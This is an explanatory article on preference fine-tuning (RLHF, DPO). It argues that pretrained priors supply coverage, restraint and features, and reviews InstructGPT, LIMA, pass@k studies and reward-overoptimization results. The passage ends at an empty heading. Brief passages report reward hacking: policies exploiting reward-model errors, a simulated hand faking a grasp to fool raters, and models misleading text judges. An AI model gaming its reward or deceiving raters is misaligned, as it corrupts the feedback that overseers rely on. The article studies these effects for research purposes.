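# Why preference fine-tuning works less well for robot and game policies than for language models

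## What preference fine-tuning does, and what it needs from the policy it starts with

Preference fine-tuning adjusts an AI model using human judgements of which of two behaviours is better. A person compares two answers to the same question, or two clips of a robot at work, and picks one. After thousands of these choices, a training procedure shifts the model towards the kind of behaviour that people picked. The method suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but would struggle to demonstrate it or write a formula that scores it.

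The best-known form of preference fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a later, simpler form. Developers of chat assistants routinely use one or the other, and OpenAI used RLHF to turn a raw language model into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Results with robots and video games have been less consistent, even though some of the first large experiments with the method, in 2017, were on simulated robots and Atari games. A common explanation is that training on an enormous amount of human writing has already taught language models to do, at least some of the time, most of what raters will later reward, so the raters' choices only have to select among behaviors the models already have. Whether this explanation is right depends on what preference fine-tuning needs from the model it starts with.

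### Policies, trajectories and pretraining

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, in practice a neural network that gives a probability to each possible next action based on what has happened so far. A control policy chooses actions for a robot or a game character, for example by turning camera images and joint angles into motor commands many times a second. A trajectory is the record of all the observations and actions in one attempt, in order, and a rollout is the process of producing one.

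A language model is also a policy. Its history is the text so far, its action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its trajectory is the prompt plus the finished response. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes RLHF and DPO in these terms. A language model's environment is known in advance and deterministic, because each action only adds the chosen token to the end of the sequence. When a robot closes its gripper on a wet cup, the result is uncertain because the cup may slip.

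Before preference fine-tuning, a language model is pretrained to predict the next token across a vast body of text, so it learns to imitate the many people who wrote that text. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good assistant should know about the misconception, but a model that imitated people faithfully would assert it half the time. The paper therefore describes the later training as selecting the desired behaviour from the model's very wide knowledge and abilities.

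The robotics counterpart to language-model pretraining is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning that copies the actions in recorded demonstrations. Both methods learn in much the same way, by predicting what a human did next, but no record of robot arms at work is comparable in size or variety to the text people have written. Other control policies start from random weights, so their first trajectories are mostly jerky, aimless movements.

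### From comparisons to a trained policy

RLHF usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning on good answers. This produces the reference policy, π₀. Preference fine-tuning then starts from π₀, and its objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from π₀.

For each of many prompts the reference policy produces two responses, y₁ and y₂, and a rater says which is better. To turn these choices into numbers, researchers assume that every response has a hidden score r(y), its reward, and that raters choose somewhat randomly, with odds that depend on the two scores. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

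P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Only the difference between the scores matters. With equal scores the rater picks either response half the time, with a gap of 1 the better one wins 73% of comparisons, and with a gap of 5 it wins 99.3%. The model is a convenience: Swamy and colleagues remark that it stops being reasonable once labels from many different raters go into one pool, as they must at scale.

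A second network, the reward model, then learns the scores. If y⁺ is the response that the rater preferred and y⁻ is the other, the loss on that comparison is −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), which is small when the network scores y⁺ well above y⁻. This is ordinary classification, and the pair could just as well be two robot trajectories.

The last stage trains the policy π against the reward model. It looks for the policy that maximizes

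(average of r(y) over responses y from π) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The second term, the KL penalty, uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses sampled from π. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts more probability on responses that π₀ would rarely give. The coefficient β sets how heavily the divergence counts against reward. Reinforcement learning optimizes π by repeatedly sampling responses, scoring them, and raising the probability of those that scored well.

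This objective has a known best answer. For a given prompt, as Rafailov and colleagues recall from earlier work, the optimal policy is

πᵣ(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. So the best penalized policy is simply the reference policy, reweighted. Every response keeps its old probability times a factor that depends on its reward, and a response that had probability zero stays at zero however good it is.

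DPO comes from reading that formula backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward: r(y) = β log(πᵣ(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. The awkward part is Z, a sum over every response the model could possibly give, which nobody can compute. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference Z cancels. The probability that a rater prefers y⁺ to y⁻ now depends on nothing but the two policies. Put a trainable policy π in the place of πᵣ, ask for the one that makes the recorded choices most probable, and the DPO loss on a comparison is

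−log σ( β log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ).

Minimizing the DPO loss raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The effect is stronger for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, a version without this weighting could make language models degenerate. DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training, but it does need the probability of each whole response under both the policy being trained and the starting policy. For a language model, this is easy to compute as the product of the token probabilities.

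RLHF and DPO aim at the same policy, and Swamy and colleagues prove that they reach it if the reward model and the policy can express the same things and optimization is exact. When the networks are limited, the two methods can differ. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO if the policy network cannot represent the ideal policy, while DPO does at least as well as RLHF if the reward model cannot represent the true reward. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares the methods when data is limited. With n comparisons, a linear reward with R parameters and a log-linear policy with P parameters, the estimation error of RLHF shrinks like √(R/n) and that of DPO like P/(βn), ignoring logarithmic factors. This may well favor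 RLHF for control, where it is often far simpler to describe success than to describe the movements that lead to it. Nika and colleagues give a similar reason for extending their analysis to multi-step problems, though they do so only for deterministic ones.

### What the reference policy contributes

The reference policy, often described simply as a "prior", helps preference fine-tuning in three separate ways. It produces the wanted behaviour often enough for raters to see it (coverage). It keeps training near human-like behaviour when the reward model errs (restraint). It also supplies the reward model with features. A policy can do one of these well and still be useless for another.

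Coverage is the easiest requirement to quantify. Suppose a task has one wanted behaviour, and r/β is 5 for that behaviour and 0 for everything else. Ideal fine-tuning then multiplies the odds of the wanted behaviour by exp(5), or about 148.4. If the reference policy produces the behaviour in 5% of attempts, the new probability is 0.05 × 148.4 / (0.05 × 148.4 + 0.95), or about 0.89. If the reference policy produces it once in a million attempts, the new probability is only about 0.000148, so the behaviour is still practically absent.

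| | Prior probability 0.05 | Prior probability 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after ideal fine-tuning | 0.89 | 0.00015 |
| Average number of attempts until the behaviour first appears | 20 | 1,000,000 |
| Share of random pairs with exactly one good attempt | 9.5% | 0.0002% |

The probabilities after fine-tuning assume a perfect reward model and a perfect optimizer, so they are too optimistic when good attempts are rare. Someone also has to collect comparisons before optimization starts. If the starting policy produces a good attempt with probability p, a random pair contains exactly one good attempt with probability 2p(1 − p). Collecting a thousand comparisons of a success with a failure would take about 10,500 random pairs if p is 0.05, and about 500 million if p is one in a million. The other pairs contain two failures or, occasionally, two successes, and they help only if the rater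 can see that one attempt was better.

Even a capable policy can produce pairs that are useless for preference fine-tuning when its two responses are identical. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes experiments on a nine-billion-parameter model from Gemma, Google's family of open language models. The baseline policy always takes the most probable token, so two runs on one prompt would give the same answer. To gather comparisons, the experimenters instead sampled each token from the five most probable, so that the responses differed. This works because most of a pretrained language model's top five tokens are sensible, while adding similar randomness to a poor robot controller mostly produces two poor attempts.

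Fine-tuning needs a penalty for moving away from the reference policy because reward models learn from a finite set of comparisons. Swamy and colleagues observe that the penalty would be unnecessary if the comparisons covered all pairs of trajectories. Real comparisons leave gaps, where the reward model may give nonsense a high score. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives an absurd response an r/β of 5. If the reference policy produces that response once in a million attempts, ideal fine-tuning raises this to about 150 in a million, which is still rare.

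So the penalty treats a rare success and a rare exploit identically. Lowering β would help the success, but raising a one-in-a-million behaviour to a probability of 0.89 takes an r/β of about 15.9 instead of 5, and at that setting an exploit mistakenly given the same score takes over too. The penalty is useful only to the extent that the reference policy already behaves sensibly. Tying a robot to its randomly initialized controller would keep it close to twitching, which offers no protection.

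Staying close to the reference policy also has a drawback, and its size depends on coverage. The bounds that Nika and colleagues derive for RLHF and DPO include, besides the estimation error, a term of the order of β times the divergence between the best unpenalized policy and the reference policy. In the example, that divergence is the natural logarithm of one over the prior, which is 3.0 for a prior of 0.05 and 13.8 for a prior of one in a million.

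A reward model for text is usually built from the fine-tuned language model by replacing the final layer, which gives token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number, as both Rafailov and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues describe. The reward model keeps the features the network has learned about grammar, tone and relevance, so the comparisons only have to teach it which of them matter. Shi and colleagues construct a case that suggests how many comparisons this can save. The true reward depends on only k of d features, and there are n comparisons. Reward learning can exploit this sparsity to keep its error below the order of √(k log d / n), while the error of DPO is at least of the order of d/n. With 10,000 features of which 10 matter, 5,000 comparisons, and constants left aside, the two expressions come to 0.14 and 2. Although this is a toy problem, it suggests why a few thousand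 comparisons might teach a reward model a lot when it starts with a good representation, and why they might teach much less to one that must first learn to interpret pixels.

### How much coverage is enough

The table suggests that a policy with poor coverage is hopeless. That is too quick, and the theory is more interesting. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, consider an algorithm that can draw responses from a model and can ask for the reward of a response. They count draws and reward labels separately, draws serving as the measure of computation. Their coverage coefficient is

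C = the largest value of πᵣ(y)/π₀(y) over all prompts and responses,

that is, how many times more probable the ideal penalized policy makes any response than the reference policy does. Roughly, C is the number of draws from π₀ that it takes to simulate one draw from πᵣ. In the worked example C is about 18 for a prior of 0.05 (0.89 over 0.05) and about 148 for a prior of one in a million. The closed form explains why it can go no higher there. The ratio is exp(r/β)/Z, and Z is at least 1 when rewards are never negative, so C cannot exceed exp(R/β), where R is the largest possible reward.

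The coefficient C is only 148 for a one-in-a-million behaviour because Foster and colleagues judge an algorithm against the best *penalized* policy. When r/β is 5, that policy shows the behaviour only 0.015% of the time. When r/β is 15.9, it shows the behaviour 89% of the time, and C rises to nearly 900,000.

An algorithm can need few labels even when coverage is poor. An earlier method, XPO, adds to the DPO objective a bonus that encourages the policy to try unfamiliar responses. The number of labels it needs grows with the square of the number of features, divided by the square of the tolerated error, and does not depend on C. However, nobody knows how to carry out its optimization in reasonable time. Foster and colleagues prove that this difficulty is not specific to XPO. With rewards between 0 and 1 and enough features, any algorithm that labels fewer than an eighth of all possible responses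 must make a number of draws on the order of the smaller of C and exp(1/(2β)). In their proof, the algorithm must find a single good response. It can try parameter settings blindly, which takes a number of draws exponential in the number of features, or it can sample from the reference policy about C times.

They also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that gets close to the best of both. It draws many pairs from the reference policy but requests labels only for pairs that differ in a direction of feature space the labelled pairs do not yet cover. The number of labels it needs does not depend on C, while the number of draws grows in proportion to C.

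The methods in common use explore passively. Online DPO, for example, repeatedly retrains on pairs of responses drawn from its latest policy, and it finds unfamiliar good behaviour only by chance. Every response it draws is labelled, so it uses as many labels as responses. Foster and colleagues cite an earlier result showing that it needs at least on the order of min(C, exp(R/β)) labels. With passive methods like this, poor coverage increases the number of human labels needed as well as the computation.

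It is unclear how far this theorem carries over to robots. It covers linear softmax policies, which amount to networks where only the last layer learns and the features below it stay fixed. It also assumes one-shot responses, where the model gives a complete answer and gets one reward, with no feedback from the environment partway through. It is a worst-case result, proved on a problem constructed to be hard, and it does not show that stacking blocks is such a problem. The theorem's distinction between samples that are easy to get and labels that are hard to get also breaks down on hardware. Sampling from a language model takes only some computing time, but each sample from a physical arm is a rollout, with a person nearby to reset the scene.

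Step-by-step structure can weaken the bound. If a behaviour has 20 steps and the reference policy gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole behaviour about once in a million attempts, though no single step is rare. Foster and colleagues show that if the ideal policy has the same step-by-step form as the reference policy, an algorithm can explore one step at a time. The work required then depends on the per-step ratio (2 in this case) rather than the ratio for the whole behaviour (about a million). To do this, the algorithm must repeatedly return to earlier states. This is easy with text, because you can feed any half-finished sentence back into the model, and most simulators allow it too, but a robot in a real kitchen can't go back this way.

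A policy that starts with good coverage can also lose it during training. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure coverage as the expected number of responses a policy must generate before an optimal one appears, the same quantity as the 20 and the million in the table. They construct a problem in which this number is at most 6 for the initial model. During plain policy-gradient training, even with exact gradients and a KL penalty, probability moves to responses that are good but not best, so the average reward keeps rising while the best response becomes exponentially rare. Training then stalls for a very long time. A penalty weak enough to let the policy reach the optimum is also too weak to prevent this loss of coverage.

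Their remedy is to keep the penalty strong and periodically reset the reference policy to the latest trained policy. In the worked example, with r/β at 5 and each round solved exactly, the probability of the one-in-a-million behaviour rises to 0.00015 after one round, 0.022 after two and 0.77 after three. But in their guarantees for algorithms that learn from samples, the number of samples still grows in proportion to the initial model's coverage number, so a behaviour that starts out this rare still requires many more samples. Resets also weaken the penalty's restraint on exploits, because the odds of an exploit that the reward model overrates grow by the same factor of 148 every round.

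*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that deliberately varied coverage. It used reinforcement learning to train small language models to produce one particular film quotation, with an automatic check instead of human raters and a reward only for the complete quotation. A model that already produced the quotation in 3.5% of samples ended at 99.9%. One that began at 0.48% reached 10%, one at 0.31% reached 0.7%, and one that never produced it never learned. Because these are different models, the comparison is not perfectly controlled. A cleaner comparison uses only the 0.48% model. When supervised training first raised its rate to 14%, the same reinforcement learning took it to 98.7%.

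When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for text that came closer to the quotation, the model that had stalled at 10% reached nearly 50%. The effect was larger on a competition mathematics problem. A model that solved it in 3.9% of attempts reached 10.2% with an all-or-nothing reward, and 92.2% when a second model gave credit for each correct intermediate step. So there is no fixed threshold for the prior. A prior of 3.5% was enough for the quotation, but 3.9% was too low for the mathematics problem until the reward became more informative. Partial credit did not always work. A version of the model that had been trained away from the answer never produced it again under either reward, though its partial credit rose.

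Human comparisons can work like partial credit, which is the most serious qualification to the idea that the starting policy must cover the successful behaviour. A rater who watches two failures may well prefer the one that came closer to success. If raters can do that reliably, a policy may improve from near-zero performance to success even if it could not produce the successful behaviour at the start.

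### The explanation under test, and three rivals

The claim is that preference fine-tuning works on language models mainly because pretraining has already supplied coverage, restraint and features, and that it works less well on robot and game policies because they usually start without them. If so, a control policy pretrained on a large body of human behaviour should respond to comparisons much as a language model does, and removing the pretraining should make it perform much worse. If preference fine-tuning succeeded from a random start with a modest number of comparisons, that would count against the claim.

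A more mundane explanation is that robot comparisons take more work to collect. A rater can compare two short answers with a little reading, but comparing two robot attempts takes two rollouts, somebody to reset the scene, and somebody to watch. On this view the method is sound, but robotics laboratories cannot collect as many labels. The effects of labeling work and coverage are hard to separate, because the work per useful comparison is the work per pair divided by the share of pairs worth comparing. Simulation helps separate them because it makes rollouts easy to collect. If labeling work were the whole explanation, simulation should remove most of the problem.

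Raters may also be unable to see enough of the behavior they are judging. A person can read a language model's whole answer, even if they can't check every fact in it, but a video clip shows only one camera angle. In one case, a simulated hand learned to look as though it had grasped a ball when it hadn't. If limited visibility is the main obstacle, replacing the raters with a true measurement of success should close most of the gap with language models, whatever policy training starts from.

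The last competing explanation is that control is a harder kind of problem. The number of actions is a weak argument for this, since Clay and colleagues point out that training over a long conversation could involve more than 10,000 actions, against 250 to 3,000 in well-known game-playing systems. Chance is a stronger argument. The closed form reweights whole trajectories, and in text the policy determines everything in a trajectory after the prompt. But if a robot drops a ball and it happens to bounce into the bin, the closed form assigns more probability to lucky bounces, which no policy can make more likely. When the environment affects the outcome, the reweighting and the DPO loss derived from it are only approximate, and comparisons reward luck as well as skill. If this explains the gap, robot and game policies should lag behind language models even with a strong prior, plentiful comparisons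 and raters who see everything.

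## Language models: selecting among behaviours learned in pretraining

The best-documented success of preference fine-tuning is InstructGPT. OpenAI made it from GPT-3, a language model that could continue almost any text but often failed to do what a user asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three stages. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned to copy them by supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked several replies to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model with six billion parameters learned to predict their choices. Finally, proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained the policy to write replies that the reward model scored highly, using 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels. The KL penalty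 applied to every token, with the supervised model as the reference policy.

The ranking stage produced many comparisons for the work it took, because a contractor ranked four to nine replies to one prompt, and a ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairwise comparisons. If every prompt had at least four replies, the 33,000 prompts gave at least 198,000 comparisons. The labels were noisy, since two contractors agreed on a pair only about 73% of the time. The reward model predicted the choices of contractors whose labels it had not trained on with 69.6% accuracy, which is close to that agreement rate.

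Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The final training run of the largest InstructGPT used 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining.

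The labels seem to have mostly drawn out abilities that GPT-3 already had. More than 96% of the fine-tuning data was in English, yet InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code. GPT-3 could do these things too, with more careful prompting. In one example, GPT-3 answered a question about a short program about half the time and otherwise produced something else, such as a list of multiple-choice options. Answering half the time is very good coverage by the standards of the previous section.

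But every model in the study started from GPT-3, so the study cannot show what the same labels would do for a network without pretraining. Raters also preferred the supervised model to GPT-3 with its best prompt, so part of the improvement came before any training on comparisons.

### Selecting without comparisons

If pretraining had already supplied the wanted behaviour, methods other than preference fine-tuning should also be able to select it, and with little data. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts and answers, without using human comparisons for training. Sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow supplied 750 of these examples, the researchers wrote 200, and 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five other systems on 300 test prompts.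 They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, on 65% of prompts, and at least as good as GPT-4's on 43%.

These percentages count ties, and DaVinci003 differs from LIMA in its pretraining as well as its fine-tuning. Alpaca 65B is a fairer comparison because it is the same LLaMA model, fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA's answers to Alpaca's. The researchers wrote 230 of the test prompts themselves, and they acknowledge that the people who wrote these had been in close contact with those who wrote the training prompts.

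Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA to test what they call the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and later training only teaches it which formats to use with people. LIMA did less well when the desired behaviour depended on judgement. Its training set had 13 examples about safety, and it responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

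In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined the effect of fine-tuning token by token. They had Llama-2-7b-chat, which had gone through supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, answer 1,000 instructions, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the untuned Llama-2-7b the same preceding text and recorded how it ranked the chat model's token. That token was the untuned model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The rest were mostly stylistic, such as greetings, "However" and the opening words of refusals. The two models differed most near the start of a reply and less as it went on.

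Lin and colleagues then gave untuned models a fixed prompt containing three worked examples in an assistant's style. On a test set of 1,000 instructions, this matched or beat Mistral-7b-Instruct, which had supervised fine-tuning, and Llama-2-70b-chat, which had both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. This is better evidence for the coverage explanation than the token counts, which show only how an untuned model would continue a good answer that it had not started. With the prompt, an untuned model wrote whole good answers itself.

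It remains unclear how much of alignment is superficial. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that LIMA and the prompting result show only that superficial methods work to some degree. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that "knowledge" and "capabilities" have no precise meaning in the hypothesis, and that its supporters cite quite different facts, such as how few examples a model needs or how few parameters have to change. The coverage explanation needs only a weaker claim than the full hypothesis, that pretrained models reasonably often produce the kind of answer raters like.

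### Can reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Style is easy to select. A harder question is whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems that its base model (the same model before reinforcement learning) could not solve. Most research on this uses verifiable rewards instead of human preferences. A program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem, or runs the model's code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. This score is almost never wrong, but it is the same for a near miss as for nonsense.

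*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started the current dispute by letting the base model try each problem many times. Its measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, it succeeds within k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on one attempt therefore has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. So pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@256 is closer to a measure of how many it can solve at all.

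In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others. The percentages below are its pass@1 and pass@256 during training.

| Training step | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
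| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training made the model four times as reliable on the training problems but slightly narrowed the range of problems it could solve. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern with several model families, in code and in visual reasoning. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics contest, the base model could solve 23 and the trained model 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base model's results. When the researchers read its reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it solved in one benchmark, they found at least one sound derivation for 24 of them.

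Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. It scores 10% on one attempt and almost 100% when allowed 128 attempts per problem. If training makes the model always solve the first problem and never solve the second, both scores become 50%.

This is selection in a fairly literal sense, and in these experiments models went beyond it by learning new behaviour from another model. A model trained to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, outperformed its base at every k that Yue and colleagues measured. Training with sampling and reward alone did not achieve this.

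Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, show that most of the gain from training can come from changing a small share of tokens. They also used verifiable rewards, which raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 contest problems. They then had the base model write the answers, but replaced its token with the trained model's first choice wherever the two models' first choices differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised accuracy to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from training. Making the base model start with the single word "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain.

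A 4% change can still be substantial. The mixed answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, nearly twice the base model's length, so they contained about 250 borrowed tokens, each of which affected everything after it. Zhang and colleagues also tried making the base model favour its own likely answers more strongly, but this gave no consistent gain on the contest problems. So training did more than make the model surer of what it already tended to write. This is compatible with the closed form in the previous section, which reweights answers by their reward and not by how probable they already were.

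Other researchers dispute the idea of a ceiling. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) cite ProRL, a 2025 project that trained for longer and reported gains on letter puzzles that the base model did badly on. They add that such evidence often comes from large mixtures of problems, which makes it hard to tell how a new ability arose. Their own test uses one family of programming puzzles in a syntax they invented, so the syntax could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 12,800 attempts (128 on each of 100 test puzzles), which puts its average success rate below roughly one in 4,000.

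Training with an all-or-nothing reward failed because there was no success to reinforce. Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. Performance improved for about 100 steps, then levelled off with almost no complete solutions. Starting from a model trained this way, they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test, and then the rate rose sharply to nearly 100%.

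This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a procedure that the base model had no practical chance of producing. It also supports part of the sceptics' case, because a reward given only for success failed until something else had made success possible. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reports a similar result from small language models on synthetic tasks. Models that could reliably carry out every step still failed to learn to combine them if they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest amount of supervised practice at combining steps, enough for the models to produce some complete solutions, made large gains possible.

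Tasks with many turns are closer to what a robot does, and here the evidence conflicts. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their released, fully trained versions on three benchmarks that require a series of tool calls. With Gemma-4-31B on a simulated shopping site, the trained version solved 26% of tasks every time, while the base model solved none every time. But within 128 attempts the base model solved 87.6% of tasks at least once, and the trained version only 56%. The base model gained more from repeated attempts in 36 of 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The base models had the help of a simple system prompt and more forgiving software for reading their tool calls. The developers have not fully disclosed how they trained the released versions, so the result cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, or separate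 the effect of verifiable rewards from that of human preferences.

*KARL* (2026) reports the opposite for an agent trained from GLM 4.5 Air, an open model. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, two attempts by the trained agent beat sixteen by the base model. Sixteen attempts may be too few to settle the question, since the base models that Yue and colleagues tested often needed tens or hundreds to catch up with their trained versions. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) cites another experiment in which reinforcement learning enabled an agent to exceed its base model's limits.

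*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that the outcome depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the conflicting findings with a two-stage account of training, but it leaves open which base models are most likely to gain new abilities, and this still seems unresolved. For preference fine-tuning, the important point is that training can sometimes overcome poor coverage, but only with another source of information, such as partial credit, demonstrations or a stronger model to copy. None of the experiments with verifiable rewards tests whether human comparisons can supply the partial credit.

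### Moving far from the reference policy

A checker that runs code is hard to fool, but a reward model learned from human choices has errors, and a policy trained against it learns to exploit them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens as a policy moves further from its starting point. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used the six-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of replies and used the labels to train new reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against these new models.

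The true score rose at first and then fell, even as the learned reward model's score went on climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that the true score under reinforcement learning follows

d × (a − b log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to each setting. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1), so a larger b, which means that errors in the reward model hurt sooner, brings the peak closer to the starting point. Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave higher true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance.

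The experiment also qualifies the idea that the KL penalty protects the policy. Gao and colleagues found that the true score depended on how far the policy had moved, whether or not there was a penalty. The penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Similarly, PPO made InstructGPT worse on several public language benchmarks, and raising the penalty never fully restored performance on two of them. Mixing in further training on pretraining text worked better. Yue and colleagues found that a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably.

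So restraint seems to come mainly from a good starting policy, and the penalty is one way to avoid moving too far from it. Gao and colleagues did not test a poor starting policy, but their results with best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest reward, suggest why one would struggle. Even with n at 60,000, this method moves the policy a KL distance of only about 10. As the previous section calculated, making a one-in-a-million behaviour reliable takes a distance of 13.8, so a policy with coverage that poor would have to move further than best-of-n sampling took it before it did anything useful.

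The same problem occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same rise and fall in methods like DPO, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for the truth, and the same formula fits. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for how the curve changes with the number of comparisons. The lack of such a law matters most to anyone who can collect only a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons.

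### What text offers without pretraining

Besides the difference in pretraining, text has several practical advantages over robot control, and these alone could account for much of the success of preference fine-tuning in language models.

A text reply is usually scored once, as a whole. In InstructGPT's training, the policy received a prompt, wrote a full reply, and got one reward, and then the episode ended. A robot's earlier movements affect the situation it has to act in next, so a mistake in the first second can ruin the rest of the attempt.

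A language model can also be given the same prompt any number of times, which is why a contractor could rank nine replies to one question, and why Sun and colleagues could draw 16 attempts at each puzzle in every training step. Any difference between two replies then comes from the policy. Two attempts by a physical robot never start from quite the same arrangement of objects, so a rater may reward the attempt that had the easier start.

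Language models also have the two other advantages mentioned in the previous section. Samples are easy to generate, so Gao and colleagues could choose from 60,000 replies to a prompt. Raters can read a whole reply, although a trained model can still mislead people who judge its text.

None of these four advantages depends on pretraining. A language model with random weights would have the same single reward, repeatable prompts and samples that are easy to generate, and a rater could read its output in full. Fine-tuning it would still fail, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the chance of producing a particular ten-token reply at random is about one in 10^47. Yue and colleagues make the same point when they contrast language with Go and Atari games, where reinforcement learning can start from scratch. They argue that language has so many more possible actions that a policy without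 a pretrained prior would hardly ever find a reward.

The value of these advantages depends on pretraining, with one exception. Being able to draw many samples easily helps only if some of them are good, and seeing the whole output helps only if there is something in it to choose between. A single reward for a reply of several thousand tokens carries very little information, and it works partly because pretraining has already settled most of the tokens. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the model's first choice of token differed before and after training at only one position in 25. The exception is being able to repeat a prompt, which allows a fair comparison however good or bad the policy is.

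In both studies of multi-turn tasks, the trained models became more reliable over a series of actions, which suggests that a single scored output is not essential. But a simulated shop can still be restarted identically and run many times with little effort, and a program can check the outcome. A physical robot usually lacks all four advantages and often has much weaker pretraining as well, so comparing it with a language model does not reveal which difference matters more. Simulated robots and Atari games are more informative because they can be restarted at will and run many times with little effort, while the policies in the first experiments had no pretraining.

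## Simulated robots and Atari games trained from random behaviour

The best evidence against the pretraining explanation predates InstructGPT. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used human comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari players from random weights. These policies had almost no coverage, their starting behaviour was not worth staying close to, and their reward models began without useful features. Most of the experiments worked, though they should have failed if comparisons could only select among behaviours that a policy already had.

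### How the training loop works

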